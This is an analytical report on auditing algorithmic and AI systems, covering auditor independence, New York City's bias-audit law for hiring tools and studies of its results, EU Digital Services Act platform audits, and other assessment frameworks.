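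Gyges wrote in September, before Anthropic published its terms. In November, METR partly disagreed with Anthropic, which is some evidence that METR has not been captured. But nobody knows what an auditor with the same access and more distance from the company would have written. Raji and colleagues cite a study from another industry that gives reason for caution, in which credit-rating teams were less accurate when they dealt directly with clients.

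Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but a bank cannot choose or dismiss its examiners. METR depends on Anthropic's continued consent, even if it takes none of the company's money.

An auditor can have close access without depending on the company's goodwill. Gujarat's auditors visited the factories under both systems, and they reported more truthfully when the factories could no longer choose or pay them. A regulator could similarly appoint an embedded team, pay it and replace its members every few years. The team might still come to share the company's assumptions, so it would be wise to keep some outside auditors who don't need the company's permission.

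### Accreditation and liability

In September 2026 several AI companies signed a White House accord that calls for independent assessments of their safeguards. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord does not define independence or specify who is qualified, so two developers could satisfy it with audits of very different rigour. The criticism is fair, although Desai runs a company that sells accredited AI assurance and would probably gain from stricter rules.

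An accrediting body certifies that an auditor is competent and follows certain rules, and it can withdraw the accreditation. Raji and colleagues found accreditation schemes in every field they surveyed where the audited party chooses and pays an outside auditor. They prefer accreditation by a professional body to government licences, because licensing tends to reduce the supply of auditors and the evidence that it improves quality is mixed. Training also helps. In one study, food inspectors who saw the same conditions disagreed 60% of the time about how to apply the health code, and a randomised trial found that training and peer review made inspections more accurate and consistent.

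Accreditation does not remove a conflict of interest. Gujarat's auditors were qualified and certified, but under the old system they falsely reported nearly three in ten readings.

Liability can reduce an auditor's incentive to pass a faulty system. Suppose an auditor would keep a $100,000 contract by falsely passing a hiring tool, and a second team re-checks one audit in five. Even if re-checking always exposes a false pass, the penalty has to exceed $500,000 before the expected loss outweighs the contract. Doubling the rate of re-checks would halve the necessary penalty. But if auditors faced large penalties for honest mistakes, good ones might leave the market or accept only narrow audits. Penalties should therefore depend on negligence or dishonesty, not just on whether a system later causes harm.

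Auditors also need protection from the companies they examine. Raji and colleagues suggest that professional standards could limit when auditors are liable, and that auditors could lose their credentials for serious misconduct, such as selling a client's information to competitors.

### Who would pay, and who would do the work

A central fund would stop companies from rewarding lenient auditors, but someone has to pay into it. The Gujarat researchers raised the money for their experiment themselves. A government could finance the fund through taxes, though the next budget might cut that money, or through a levy on the companies whose systems need auditing. With a levy, the industry would pay for audits, but no company could decide which auditor receives its money.

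Critics could reply that this only moves the conflict of interest to the regulator, which may be under political pressure or too friendly with the industry. Duflo and colleagues acknowledge a related risk that, over time, the people doing the re-checks might collude with the auditors. Publishing the re-check results would make collusion easier to detect. The new system may also be worth its cost, since the researchers tentatively estimate that it cost about $1,300 per factory and produced benefits of about $7,300, mostly from lower pollution.

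A shortage of auditors may be harder to solve. Bramwell (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, argues that the Illinois law describes a profession that does not exist. The same few organisations keep appearing, and METR works at both Anthropic and OpenAI. Gujarat could assign auditors at random because 42 audit firms were working there in the experiment's first year. With only a few qualified evaluators, random assignment would make little difference, and a regulator would hesitate to disqualify one.

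The shortage is probably less severe for social impact audits. Assessing whether a frontier model could undermine its own controls takes rare expertise, but many statisticians could run a paired test of a hiring tool, and employment lawyers could advise on the criterion. Raji and colleagues want accreditation to be open to public interest groups, law firms and journalists as well as academics. Cities and states could therefore start assigning auditors to hiring tools well before anyone can assign them to frontier developers.

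## What did New York City's compulsory bias audits produce?

New York City's Local Law 144 was the first law to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. The city council passed it in 2021, and the city began enforcing it in July 2023. Employers must publish the results, so outsiders can examine how compulsory audits work in practice.

### Which tools the law covers

The law covers software that scores, ranks or classifies people who have applied for a job or are up for promotion at a New York City office. It applies to early screening as well as final decisions, but not to software that searches CV databases for people to invite to apply. The tool must also "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) limits this to cases where the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives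 it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's.

Each employer decides whether its own hiring meets this definition. Suppose two employers buy the same tool. One gives the tool's score a weight of 40% and gives interviews and references 30% each, so it needs an audit. The other gives the score and interviews 40% each and references 20%, so it does not need one. Applicants cannot see these weights. A scoring formula that a manager wrote by hand is also exempt, however unfair it is, because the definition applies only if a computer helped choose the inputs and their importance.

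An independent auditor must audit each covered tool every year. The employer must post a summary on its website showing the number of applicants, the selection rates and the impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. It must also warn applicants at least ten business days before it uses the tool, but doesn't have to offer them another way to apply. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

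The law sets no pass mark, and the department's guidance, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), confirms that employers need not act on a bad result. Other laws still forbid discrimination, but a different agency, the city's Commission on Human Rights, handles those complaints. Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) explain in *Auditing Work* that the law relied on publicity instead. Informed applicants and worries about reputation were supposed to push employers and vendors towards fairer tools.

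### The impact ratio and the four-fifths rule

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 men and 40 women advance. The women's impact ratio is their selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group, or 0.40 ÷ 0.50 = 0.8.

US federal guidelines from 1978 generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that a hiring practice disproportionately rejects one group, whether or not the employer intended it. This is known as the four-fifths rule. In the example, the ratio for women is exactly 0.8. Whether a ratio is above or below 0.8 doesn't settle whether there was illegal discrimination. Local Law 144 never mentions the rule, but employers know that a ratio below 0.8 could be used against them in court.

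The rule does not account for sample size. If 5 of 10 men and 3 of 10 women advance, the ratio is 0.6, but the difference could easily be due to chance. If 5,000 of 10,000 men and 4,100 of 10,000 women advance, the ratio is an acceptable 0.82, but chance would almost never produce so large a gap.

Small groups can also distort every other group's ratio, because each group's rate is divided by the highest group's rate. The city's final rule includes an example audit of 168 applicants, only four of whom are Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander men. Three of the four scored above the median, which tied them for the highest rate at 75%. If the fourth had also scored above it, the highest rate would have been 100%, and the ratio for black men would have fallen from 0.67 to 0.50 with no change in their own scores.

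Auditors may leave a group out of the ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data. This rule is a poor safeguard against unreliable ratios, because reliability depends on the number of people in the group, not their share of the data. The four men make up 2.4% of the model audit, so the auditor has to include them, but in a pool of 100,000 applicants, an auditor could leave out a group of 1,900.

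A further problem is that, for tools that give scores, the auditor must count the share of each group that scores above the median, whatever cut-off the employer uses. Suppose men's and women's scores both follow a bell curve, and the men's average is a quarter of a standard deviation higher. About 55% of men and 45% of women score above the median, a ratio of 0.82. If the employer interviews only the top 10% of applicants, about 12.2% of the men and 7.8% of the women get interviews, a ratio of 0.64.

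### Searching for the audits

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues recruited 155 students to look for the audits as a job seeker would. In October and November 2023, the students searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The study found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants, including two that turned up when the researchers emailed employers. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city at the time, 14 had posted an audit report.

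The sample came mainly from companies that hire Cornell University graduates, so it provides little evidence about shops or warehouses. The students also didn't submit applications, so they would have missed any notices sent only to applicants. But neither limitation is likely to explain why they found so few audit reports, because employers have to post those publicly.

The low count still doesn't prove that employers broke the law. An employer without an audit on its website might not use such a tool, might never have heard of the law, or might have decided that its tool is exempt. It might also be waiting for an auditor, hiding a bad result or posting the report somewhere hard to find. Wright and colleagues use the term *null compliance* for this situation, in which outsiders cannot tell whether an employer that has published nothing is breaking the law. Outsiders also can't count the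 employers that are required to comply, so they can't calculate what share of them do.

Replies to the researchers' emails suggest that exemptions matter a great deal. Of the 26 employers that answered, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One company used automated hiring tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for New York jobs. Another had published an audit but argued in a long disclaimer that its tool was not covered.

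Some employers probably hid bad results. Several auditors told the researchers that clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. One employer took down a report that showed ratios below 0.8 for two groups, though it may have stopped using the tool. Wright and colleagues point out that publishing a low ratio could help someone sue. The fines for a single violation of Local Law 144 total at most $547,500 a year, and a lawsuit could cost much more. An employer with a 1% chance of receiving that maximum fine would have an expected cost of only $5,475.

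### What the published audits contained

In a larger search lasting 18 months, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025, *Auditing the Audits*) found 44 reports containing 116 audits, each covering one tool and one type of job. Two of the six researchers work for the American Civil Liberties Union, which campaigns on discrimination, but the team has published its data and code for others to check.

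Of the 116 audits, 53% had at least one impact ratio below 0.8. All the low ratios came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex together, rather than by sex alone. Wright and colleagues had reported a result that sounds far more reassuring, with only 9 of 386 individual ratios (2.3%) below 0.8.

The two figures are compatible because one counts audits and the other counts ratios. The 13 different reports in Wright and colleagues' study had about 30 ratios each. If every ratio had an independent 2.3% chance of falling below 0.8, about half of all audits with 30 ratios would contain at least one below that level. Ratios within an audit are not independent, and the two studies covered different audits, but the calculation shows that both figures could easily be true. A single low ratio among 30 is therefore weak evidence against a tool, especially if the group is small.

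Many reports were hard to interpret. The law requires employers to state when they began using a tool, but the researchers couldn't find that date for 86% of the audits. They also couldn't tell which job the tool was for in 62% of the audits, though the law doesn't require employers to disclose that. The city's ratio compares each group's selection rate with the highest group's rate, so it can't exceed 1. More than half of the audits contained a ratio above 1, which means those auditors had used a different comparison group.

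Some audits also appeared to report the same results under different employers' names. For example, reports posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington on tools from the vendor HireVue seemed to share some underlying analyses. The 116 audits therefore provide less independent evidence than 116 separate analyses would.

Tracking changes over time was harder still. Of the 25 reports from 2023, only 13 had a counterpart from 2024. Some employers or auditors posted the new report at the old web address, which erased the previous one. Without version numbers, readers could not tell whether a changed ratio reflected a different tool or different applicants.

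### Applicants of unknown sex or race

In 83% of the audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants. In several audits, these applicants far outnumbered the rest. The law requires only that the auditor leave them out of the ratios and report how many there were.

Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much difference the missing people could make. Suppose 50 people of unknown sex applied in addition to the 100 men and 100 women in the earlier example. The method assumes that all 50 were women and keeps the men's selection rate at 50%. If none of the 50 advanced, the women's rate would be 40 ÷ 150, or 27%, and their ratio would be 0.53. If all of them advanced, the women's rate would be 90 ÷ 150, or 60%, and the ratio would be 1.2. The published figure of 0.8 is consistent with anything from serious bias against women to a modest advantage for them.

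The possible range is even wider than that, because some of the missing people could be men. If 25 were women who advanced and 25 were men who didn't, 52% of women and 40% of men would have advanced, a ratio of 1.3.

Gerchick and colleagues applied their method to the audits that disclosed the number of unknown applicants and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. This worst case assumes that the missing applicants all belong to one group, which they accept is unlikely. They also tested the assumption that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones. In the example, 25 of the 50 missing applicants would then be women, and the women's ratio would lie between 0.64 and 1.04 if the men's rate stayed at 50%. Under that assumption, 28% of the published ratios could have been below 0.8.

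Both percentages measure how many published ratios could cross the threshold if the auditor knew the sex or race of the people for whom it is unknown, not how many tools are biased. Employers know whether each of those people advanced, so Gerchick and colleagues recommend that auditors also report the selection rate for that group, which might narrow the range.

### Pooled data and invented data

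An employer can rely on an audit that combines data from many employers if the employer has contributed its own data or has never used the tool before. ADP, which supplies such tools, told the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection that a separate audit for each employer would duplicate work and burden small and medium-sized businesses. This argument is reasonable, and a small employer may also have too few applicants for a meaningful audit of its own.

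But pooling data across employers can hide a disparity at one of them. Suppose a company has 100 male and 100 female applicants, of whom 50 men and 25 women advance, a ratio of 0.5. Other employers contribute 4,900 men and 4,900 women, half of whom advance in each group. The combined rates are 50% for men and 49.5% for women, so the company can publish a ratio of 0.99. Publishing its own figures beside the pooled ones would expose the disparity and take little extra work.

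Auditors may use "test data" when there is too little historical data for a statistically significant audit. The city has set no standards for test data, saying it wants to leave room for best practices to develop. About 16% of the reports used it, and some of the results were meaningless. In at least one audit, the applicants' scores came from a random-number generator. Such an audit measures the generator, and because its scores are unrelated to race or sex, any gap between groups comes from chance.

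Test data could have been the most informative part of the system, because an auditor could use them to run paired tests. The city's rules allow this when historical data are scarce, and because the rules set only minimum requirements, an auditor could add a paired test to any audit.

### What auditors said in interviews

Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners, most of them involved in auditing, in the second half of 2023. Most of the auditors liked the law's aim but did not think it worked well. They complained that the definition of a covered tool was too open to interpretation, and some blamed lobbying by vendors and large employers for weakening it.

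Auditors also commonly had trouble getting data. The law places duties on employers, but vendors often hold the records. One auditor called the vendor the "only adversarial" party and had to press it hard for the data. Others said non-disclosure agreements between vendors and employers had blocked access.

The auditors also had a lot of freedom in choosing data. One said that someone acting in bad faith could "very easily pick rows" that gave excellent results. The city's guidance says that an audit should explain any limits on the data, such as using only one region or period, but does not prohibit them.

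Some clients had no record of applicants' sex or race. The city forbids auditors to infer these, but interviewees said that auditors often guessed them from names. One client with no data on gender assumed that half its applicants were men and half were women, as in the national population. Labelling applicants at random to match that split would hide any bias. In the example of 100 men and 100 women, 90 of the 200 applicants advance. Random labels would put about 45 of those 90 in each group, giving a ratio close to 1 instead of 0.8.

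It was also unclear who counted as an auditor. Some interviewees only calculated the ratios, while others also advised clients on how to improve them or prepared clients for an audit by someone else. Some employers had another of their own departments do the audit, although the city's rules bar auditors from working for the employer.

These accounts come from a small group of auditors, and not every firm with a published audit agreed to take part. Auditors would also benefit from a broader law. But they had little reason to describe how easily the audits they sell can be manipulated, and several of their complaints match what Gerchick and colleagues later found in the reports.

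### The State Comptroller's review

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the city's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The review described the enforcement as "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Timko and Schmidt give a fuller account in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, written for DCI Consulting Group, which sells bias audits.

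The department relied mostly on complaints, and the Comptroller's staff tested how easy it was to make one. Most of their calls to 311, the city's information line, never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law. Most of the test calls were not recorded as complaints about hiring tools, so the very low number of official complaints is poor evidence that applicants had nothing to complain about.

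The department had reviewed 32 companies and found hardly any violations. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and identified 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and how the results were posted. Researchers had already listed all 32 companies as publishing audits, so neither review covered employers that had published nothing.

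Wright and colleagues thought the department could not investigate without a complaint. The Comptroller's office concluded that it could, but rarely did. The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and that limited resources had led it to rely on complaints. The first part of that reply is unconvincing because the department rarely looked for violations.

The department agreed to adopt 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, including better handling of complaints and closer checks of the audits. It declined to study why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations on its own initiative. It also would not commit to investigating all 17 potential violations.

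The rules appear unchanged. In the summer of 2026, the city's page for the rule, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*, still listed the 2023 version. The department's main page on the law, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, mentioned no amendment or penalty, but it still said that enforcement "will begin" in July 2023, so the missing mention of penalties is weak evidence that none were imposed.

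Enforcement may become stricter. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a more aggressive department with more money and staff under its new commissioner, Sam Levine, though it is describing the department's work in general. New York City Council's *A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) also orders a study of how automated hiring tools and other algorithms affect employees.

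### The case for the law

Defenders can reply that the law produced public evidence and a market for audits where neither had existed. Gerchick and colleagues collected reports from 31 organisations, covering tools from 22 vendors and audits by 11 auditors. The missing data, the pooling and the random scores could be documented only because employers had to publish reports. One auditor compared the law to the first pancake, which always comes out badly but has to be made before the better ones.

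The law may also have changed some companies' behaviour. Wright and colleagues think its most likely benefit is that it makes employers measure what their tools do and discuss whether they need them. Auditors told Groves and colleagues that clients had begun to consider AI more carefully, and some clients bought wider advice. But some auditors found this advisory work more profitable than the audits, which gives them a reason to keep clients happy.

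Another defence of hiring tools is that human recruiters may be worse. In a public comment on the draft rules, one person argued that recruiters glance at a CV for ten seconds, decide by instinct and leave no record of why. The law doesn't require employers to publish impact ratios for decisions that people make without a covered tool, so an applicant who learns that a tool has an impact ratio of 0.75 cannot tell whether a human recruiter would be fairer. If an employer abandons its tool because of the law, discrimination could rise or fall.

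These are good arguments for having tried the law and for keeping the duty to publish. They defend the audits themselves much less well, because a market for audits protects applicants only if the audits can detect bias.

### Which failures came from where

Many of the worst audits may have complied with the rules, so fixing the weak enforcement described in the Comptroller's review would have left many of the law's problems in place.

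| Problem | Source | Would strict enforcement have fixed it? |
|---|---|---|
| Employers withhold bad audits | Enforcement | Mostly, if the department actively looked for them |
| Employers decide that their tools are exempt | Scope | Only where they misread the definition |
| A tool rejects older or disabled applicants | Scope | No, because audits cover only sex and race or ethnicity |
| Applicants' sex or race is unknown | Data | No, because auditors only have to count these people |
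| Pooled data hide one employer's results | Data | No, because the rules allow pooling |
| Auditors use guessed or random data | Data | Partly, because the city bans guessed demographics but has no standards for test data |
| The median hides bias at the real cut-off | Metric | No, because the rules require the median |

The first US settlement over algorithmic hiring bias, in 2023, concerned software that automatically rejected older applicants. An audit under Local Law 144 would not have tested for age bias, which is outside the law's scope.

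The law's scope and enforcement best explain why so few audits appeared, although nobody can say how much each contributed without knowing how many employers use covered tools. The published audits reveal little about any particular employer because of the data and metric they used.

Wright and colleagues suggest that a better law could set a minimum impact ratio. A minimum alone would probably have made the evidence worse, because employers would have had even more reason to declare their tools exempt, use pooled data that made their results look better, or choose other convenient data. The rules would have allowed much of this. A minimum makes sense only after the city requires each employer to report its own results at the cut-off it uses, with a proper account of the missing applicants.

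## What do other audit frameworks require, and what have they found?

New York's law requires a specific calculation on a tool's results. Under most other frameworks, auditors mainly review an organisation's procedures or a system's documents, and few test how the system behaves. A pass therefore means something different under each framework, as the table shows for the vendor of a hiring tool.

| What the auditor checks | What a pass establishes | What it leaves open |
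|---|---|---|
| Procedures: does the vendor have a process for finding bias, and does it follow the process? | The vendor followed its process in the cases checked | Whether the process finds bias |
| Documents: does the tool's technical file meet a list of requirements? | The file describes an acceptable tool | Whether the tool in use matches the file |
| Behaviour: do paired CVs get the same scores? | The tool treated the tested CVs alike | How it treats other CVs, and whether the vendor would notice a fault |

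### The EU's yearly platform audits

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) has the most developed of these regimes. Under Article 37, very large platforms and search engines must each pay for an independent audit every year. The audit covers dozens of duties, such as publishing data on content moderation and letting users switch off personalised recommendations. The most open-ended duties, in Articles 34 and 35, require platforms to assess and reduce systemic risks, such as threats to elections.

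The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) sets out the audit methods. Before the audit starts, the platform describes its internal controls and the benchmarks it uses to judge its own compliance. The auditor estimates the risk of reaching a wrong conclusion on each duty and chooses methods to reduce that risk. For every duty, the auditor must test the platform's controls and analyse evidence of compliance. The auditor has to test the service itself only if they have reasonable doubts or consider such tests necessary.

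The auditor's criteria come from the platform's own benchmarks, which is a serious weakness. Suppose a platform aims to answer 80% of complaints within a month and answers 85%. An auditor who thinks the target is too low can criticise it and still find the platform compliant.

For each duty, the auditor reaches one of three conclusions:

- **Positive:** the platform complied.
- **Positive with comments:** the platform complied, but the auditor criticises its benchmarks or recommends improvements.
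- **Negative:** the platform did not comply.

Auditors must reach each conclusion with "reasonable assurance", a high but not absolute level of confidence, or explain why they can't. One negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. The platform must publish the report within three months of the audit's completion, according to EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database.

### Two rounds of results

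In the first round, published in 2024, all of the 19 services except Wikipedia received a negative report, according to Compact's *From regulation to reality*. In the second round, in late 2025, 19 of the 21 services that published reports received a negative opinion, according to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*. Snapchat received a positive opinion with comments, and only Stripchat, a pornography site, received a fully positive one.

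Readers learn very little from these overall opinions, because a single breach is enough to make one negative. Only 6% of the individual conclusions in the second round were negative. At that rate, if each audit covered 50 duties and the conclusions were independent, about 95% of services would still fail overall. A platform that sent some notices late would get the same overall opinion as one that had never assessed its risks to children. Some auditors therefore add finer categories. For example, the report on Google's app store (Google, 2025) separates "partial compliance" from "not in compliance".

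The conclusions on individual duties are more informative. Between the two rounds, the share of positive conclusions rose from 72% to 79%, and the share of negative ones fell from 11% to 6%. Compact interprets this as a measurable improvement in compliance. The figures come from KPMG, which carries out some of the audits, and the second round included four services that had not published an audit before.

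Another reason for caution is that auditors sometimes withhold a conclusion. The three published shares add up to 100% in both years, so they seem to exclude withheld conclusions. Suppose an auditor finds breaches of 11 out of 100 duties in the first year. If the platform changes nothing but the auditor withholds a conclusion on 5 of those 11 the next year, the negative share falls from 11% to about 6% (6 out of 95). Nobody has shown that this explains the trend, but readers cannot rule it out from the percentages alone.

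In the second round, platforms did worst on Article 16(5), which requires them to promptly tell people who report illegal content about the decision and how to challenge it. KPMG found that 43% of the audit reports had a negative conclusion on this duty.

Published comparisons go no further than the second round of audits. The third round covers 2025–26, and its reports would appear around the end of November 2026 if it follows the earlier timetable. It also covers platforms' commitments under a code of conduct on disinformation, and auditors may use the Commission's 2025 guidelines on protecting minors as benchmarks.

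### Who the auditors are, and when they stay silent

The large accounting and consulting firms EY, Deloitte and KPMG carried out 17 of the first 19 audits under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA). *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) reviewed how all 19 reports dealt with systemic risks. Most auditors checked whether the platform had a documented process for assessing risks and had linked each risk to a countermeasure. They seldom judged whether the assessment was right. They mostly recommended clearer policies and better records.

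The three firms belong to an industry group, the European Contact Group, which advises auditors in many cases not to give a conclusion on a duty that the Commission is investigating. In the first round, auditors withheld conclusions on systemic risks for AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. The group argues that the Commission may hold important evidence that the auditor has not seen. Albert suspects that auditors also fear liability if the Commission later contradicts them. The group's argument has some merit, but the Commission may hold unseen evidence about any duty, and an auditor could state a conclusion and its limits. Withholding the conclusion removes the independent check where there is most reason to suspect a breach.

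The consultancy FTI, which audited X in the first round, did not follow this advice. It was the only auditor to reach negative conclusions on systemic risks. FTI found that X had not properly assessed how its recommendations, moderation and advertising affected those risks. X told FTI that it had assessed data-related risks separately, but could not produce the assessment.

X declined to carry out FTI's recommendations on systemic risks, citing the Commission's investigation and uncertainty about what the law required. It then hired a different auditor, BDO, which belongs to the industry group. BDO gave no conclusion on the duties under investigation, so its report does not show whether X had corrected the faults FTI found.

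X's switch of auditors resembles what Lam and colleagues call opinion shopping, in which a company looks for an auditor likely to be more favourable. X may have had other reasons, and some EU rules on financial audits require companies to change auditors periodically to protect independence. But those rules apply whatever the last auditor found, whereas X could choose both when to switch and whom to hire.

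### The same rule, tested in different ways

The DSA reports also show how much depends on an auditor's choice of method. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) compared the first-round reports on four platforms: YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, audited by EY, and TikTok, audited by KPMG.

| Rule | YouTube | Facebook and Instagram | TikTok |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users can change how recommendations work | Auditor compared recommendations before and after changing the settings | Auditor checked that the settings were available and easy to reach | Auditor could not get enough evidence that the settings worked throughout the period |
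| Platforms must protect minors, including from profiled advertisements | Auditor reported that YouTube told minors from adults with "reasonable accuracy", but gave no figures | Auditor accepted the ages that users had stated | Auditor withheld a conclusion on the general duty to protect minors |
| Advertisers cannot target people by sensitive data, such as health | Auditor relied on an approved list of targeting options | Auditor noted that contracts made the advertiser responsible for the data | Auditor tested whether the system blocked forbidden keywords |

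The checks on Facebook and Instagram were much weaker than the one on YouTube, because a setting can be easy to find but have no effect. A keyword filter would also miss an advertiser who reached people with an illness through their interest in a support group.

Solarova and colleagues point out that TikTok's auditor gave negative conclusions where it admitted it lacked evidence, while auditors passed other platforms on evidence that was no better. This penalises candour and makes it unclear what a negative conclusion means, since the Commission's rules require reasonable assurance that the platform did not comply.

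The comparison covers only the public versions of the reports, and the confidential versions may describe better tests. But other reviewers have similar complaints. DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) criticises missing criteria, limited testing and auditors' reluctance to test recommender systems. *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026) examined all 19 first-round reports and found significant problems in how auditors verified the platforms' transparency practices.

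### An independent test of TikTok

*The DSA's Blind Spot*, an independent audit that Solarova also led, tested one of these rules from outside. The DSA bans platforms from showing profiled advertisements to users they know to be minors. The law counts content as an advertisement only if someone pays the platform to promote it, so the ban usually doesn't cover a video that a cosmetics company pays an influencer to make.

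In December 2025 the researchers ran pairs of automated accounts from Germany. One account in each pair had a stated age of 16 or 17 and the other 20 or 21, but both had the same gender and interest (beauty, fitness or gaming). Each account watched, liked and saved videos on its topic and skipped the rest, for an hour a day over ten days. An AI model then sorted the commercial videos into formal advertisements, which TikTok is paid to show, and other promotions, whether or not creators had labelled them. The model's classifications of advertisement type matched those of human checkers about 89% of the time.

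The minors' accounts saw 28 formal advertisements, compared with more than 500 for the adults' accounts. Only 4 of the 28 matched the account's interest. But the minors' accounts also saw 237 other promotions, and 217 of these (92%) matched it. Creators had labelled only 14 of the 237 as commercial.

To measure profiling, the researchers compared how often promotions on a topic appeared for the account with that interest and for the other accounts in the same age group. Beauty made up 92% of the promotions shown to the 16-year-old beauty account and 6% of those shown to the other two minors. This gap of 86 percentage points far exceeds the gaps of 10 to 16 points for formal advertisements shown to adults.

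This is good evidence that the feed gave minors promotions that matched their interests, which has the same effect on a teenager whatever TikTok intended. It is weaker evidence that TikTok targeted minors with advertising, because an account that likes only beauty videos will get more beauty videos of every kind, including unlabelled promotions. The adult accounts had similarly large gaps for unlabelled promotions, between 60 and 87 points.

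The researchers also conclude that TikTok complied with the ban on profiled formal advertisements, but 28 advertisements are too few to establish this. For the gaming minor, 3 of 7 formal advertisements were about gaming, compared with 2 of 21 for the other minors. The difference is statistically significant in the researchers' test, though they warn against relying on such small numbers. In an exact test, which suits small samples better, chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about 8% of the time. The data are therefore consistent with both full compliance and some profiling.

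The results show that a platform can pass an official audit while the problem the rule is meant to address remains. The DSA requires platforms to give creators a way to label commercial posts. DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* compared official audit reports on eight platforms popular with influencers and found that the auditors had judged all eight compliant with this duty, though the rigour of their assessments varied widely. TikTok has a labelling tool, but creators did not use it for 94% of the promotions shown to the minors' accounts, and the duty does not require TikTok to correct these omissions.

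### Adding behavioural tests to official audits

Solarova and colleagues propose adding tests of this kind to the official audits. In their example, two groups of automated users, aged 14 to 17 and 18 to 25, share the same interests and use a platform for up to an hour a day over 20 days. The auditor compares how many personalised advertisements each group sees. Using the same test on every platform would make the results comparable, and repeating it would show whether compliance lasts.

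The proposal would need little or no change in the law, because the European Commission's rules already state that audits of algorithms should include tests, and mention simulated environments, scraping and adversarial testing. But the rules lack a clear minimum for testing that an auditor can't replace with a check of the settings page.

Under the suggested pass mark, the researchers would conclude that a platform profiles minors unless minors see significantly fewer personalised advertisements than adults. But a small test often fails to detect a real difference, so a platform that obeys the rule could wrongly fail. A platform that profiles minors less than adults could also pass, although the DSA bans such profiling completely. *The DSA's Blind Spot* compares minors with different interests, which is a better basis for a pass mark if the auditor uses enough accounts and sets the smallest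 gap that matters in advance.

### The EU AI Act's self-assessments

The EU's AI Act requires a conformity assessment for "high-risk" systems, including those used in hiring, education and access to public benefits. For most of these uses, the provider does the assessment itself, with no outside body involved. It checks that its quality management meets the Act's requirements, that the technical documentation shows a compliant system, and that the design process and later monitoring match the documentation. It then signs a declaration, applies the CE mark (the EU's general sign of conformity) and registers the system. A substantial change to the system requires a new assessment.

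Outside bodies have a larger role in two areas. A provider of biometric systems, such as face recognition, needs an outside check unless it has fully applied recognised standards. AI inside products such as medical devices falls under the rules for those products, which often require an outside check.

The Act as passed in 2024 set August 2026 as the date when the duties for most high-risk systems would start. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to no later than December 2027 for systems such as hiring tools and August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. On either timetable, it is too early to judge the assessments' results. Outsiders will also find the assessments harder to study than the DSA audits, because the technical documentation goes to the authorities on request and not to the public.

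A self-assessment still has some value, because a provider that signs a false declaration risks a penalty and a regulator can use the file as a starting point. But it is an internal audit, so an applicant has no independent evidence that the hiring tool behaves as the file describes.

### Certificates and voluntary frameworks

ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for how organisations manage AI, requires them to set a policy, assess the risks and effects of their systems, choose controls and review whether the controls work. A certification body first examines the organisation's documents and then checks that staff follow them. It usually returns every year and repeats the full audit after three years. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for the certification bodies themselves, including the competence of their auditors.

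Enough companies have adopted the standard that certificates are a selling point, and Anthropic and Amazon Web Services both hold one. Full audit reports are normally private, so outsiders cannot analyse them as researchers did New York's. We lack public evidence that certified organisations treat people better than others do. A certified vendor could follow its procedures perfectly and still sell a hiring tool with an impact ratio of 0.6, because the standard sets no limit on that ratio.

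NIST, the US standards agency, published its AI risk management framework in 2023 as voluntary guidance. The framework groups an organisation's work under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. It doesn't lead to a certificate, so an organisation can say it follows the framework without having passed an audit.

NIST's ARIA programme, launched in 2024, comes closer to a test of social impact. For each application, evaluators test the model's abilities, some people try to make the application fail, and others use it under more ordinary conditions. The pilot used low-stakes tasks, such as planning meals and discussing television programmes without revealing the plot. Such tasks can show whether the method is workable, but not whether a tool used by a bank or an employer is safe.

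Singapore's AI Verify, launched in 2022, combines a questionnaire about procedures with software that tests a model's fairness, robustness and explainability. Companies can run it themselves, and it sets no ethical pass mark. A company chooses which groups and fairness metric to test, so how informative a good report is depends on those choices. In 2025 its organisers ran a pilot that paired 17 organisations using generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. The pilot is evidence that outside testing is feasible, but it was not designed to measure whether the tests reduced harm.

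### Two procedures for auditors

*Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, a 2020 paper by Raji and co-authors, describes an internal audit for use before a product is released. The auditors work for the company but not for the team that builds the product. They define the product's intended use and the company's ethical principles, map who is involved, and collect documents on the data and the model. They then test the product, rank possible failures by likelihood and severity, and recommend whether to release, change or abandon the product.

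This procedure can stop a harmful product before anyone uses it, which few outside audits can do. The paper illustrates the procedure with imaginary examples, a child-abuse screening tool and a photo booth triggered by smiles, so it doesn't show how the procedure works when a company is under pressure to launch on time. The company can also ignore the recommendation, and the public may never learn of it.

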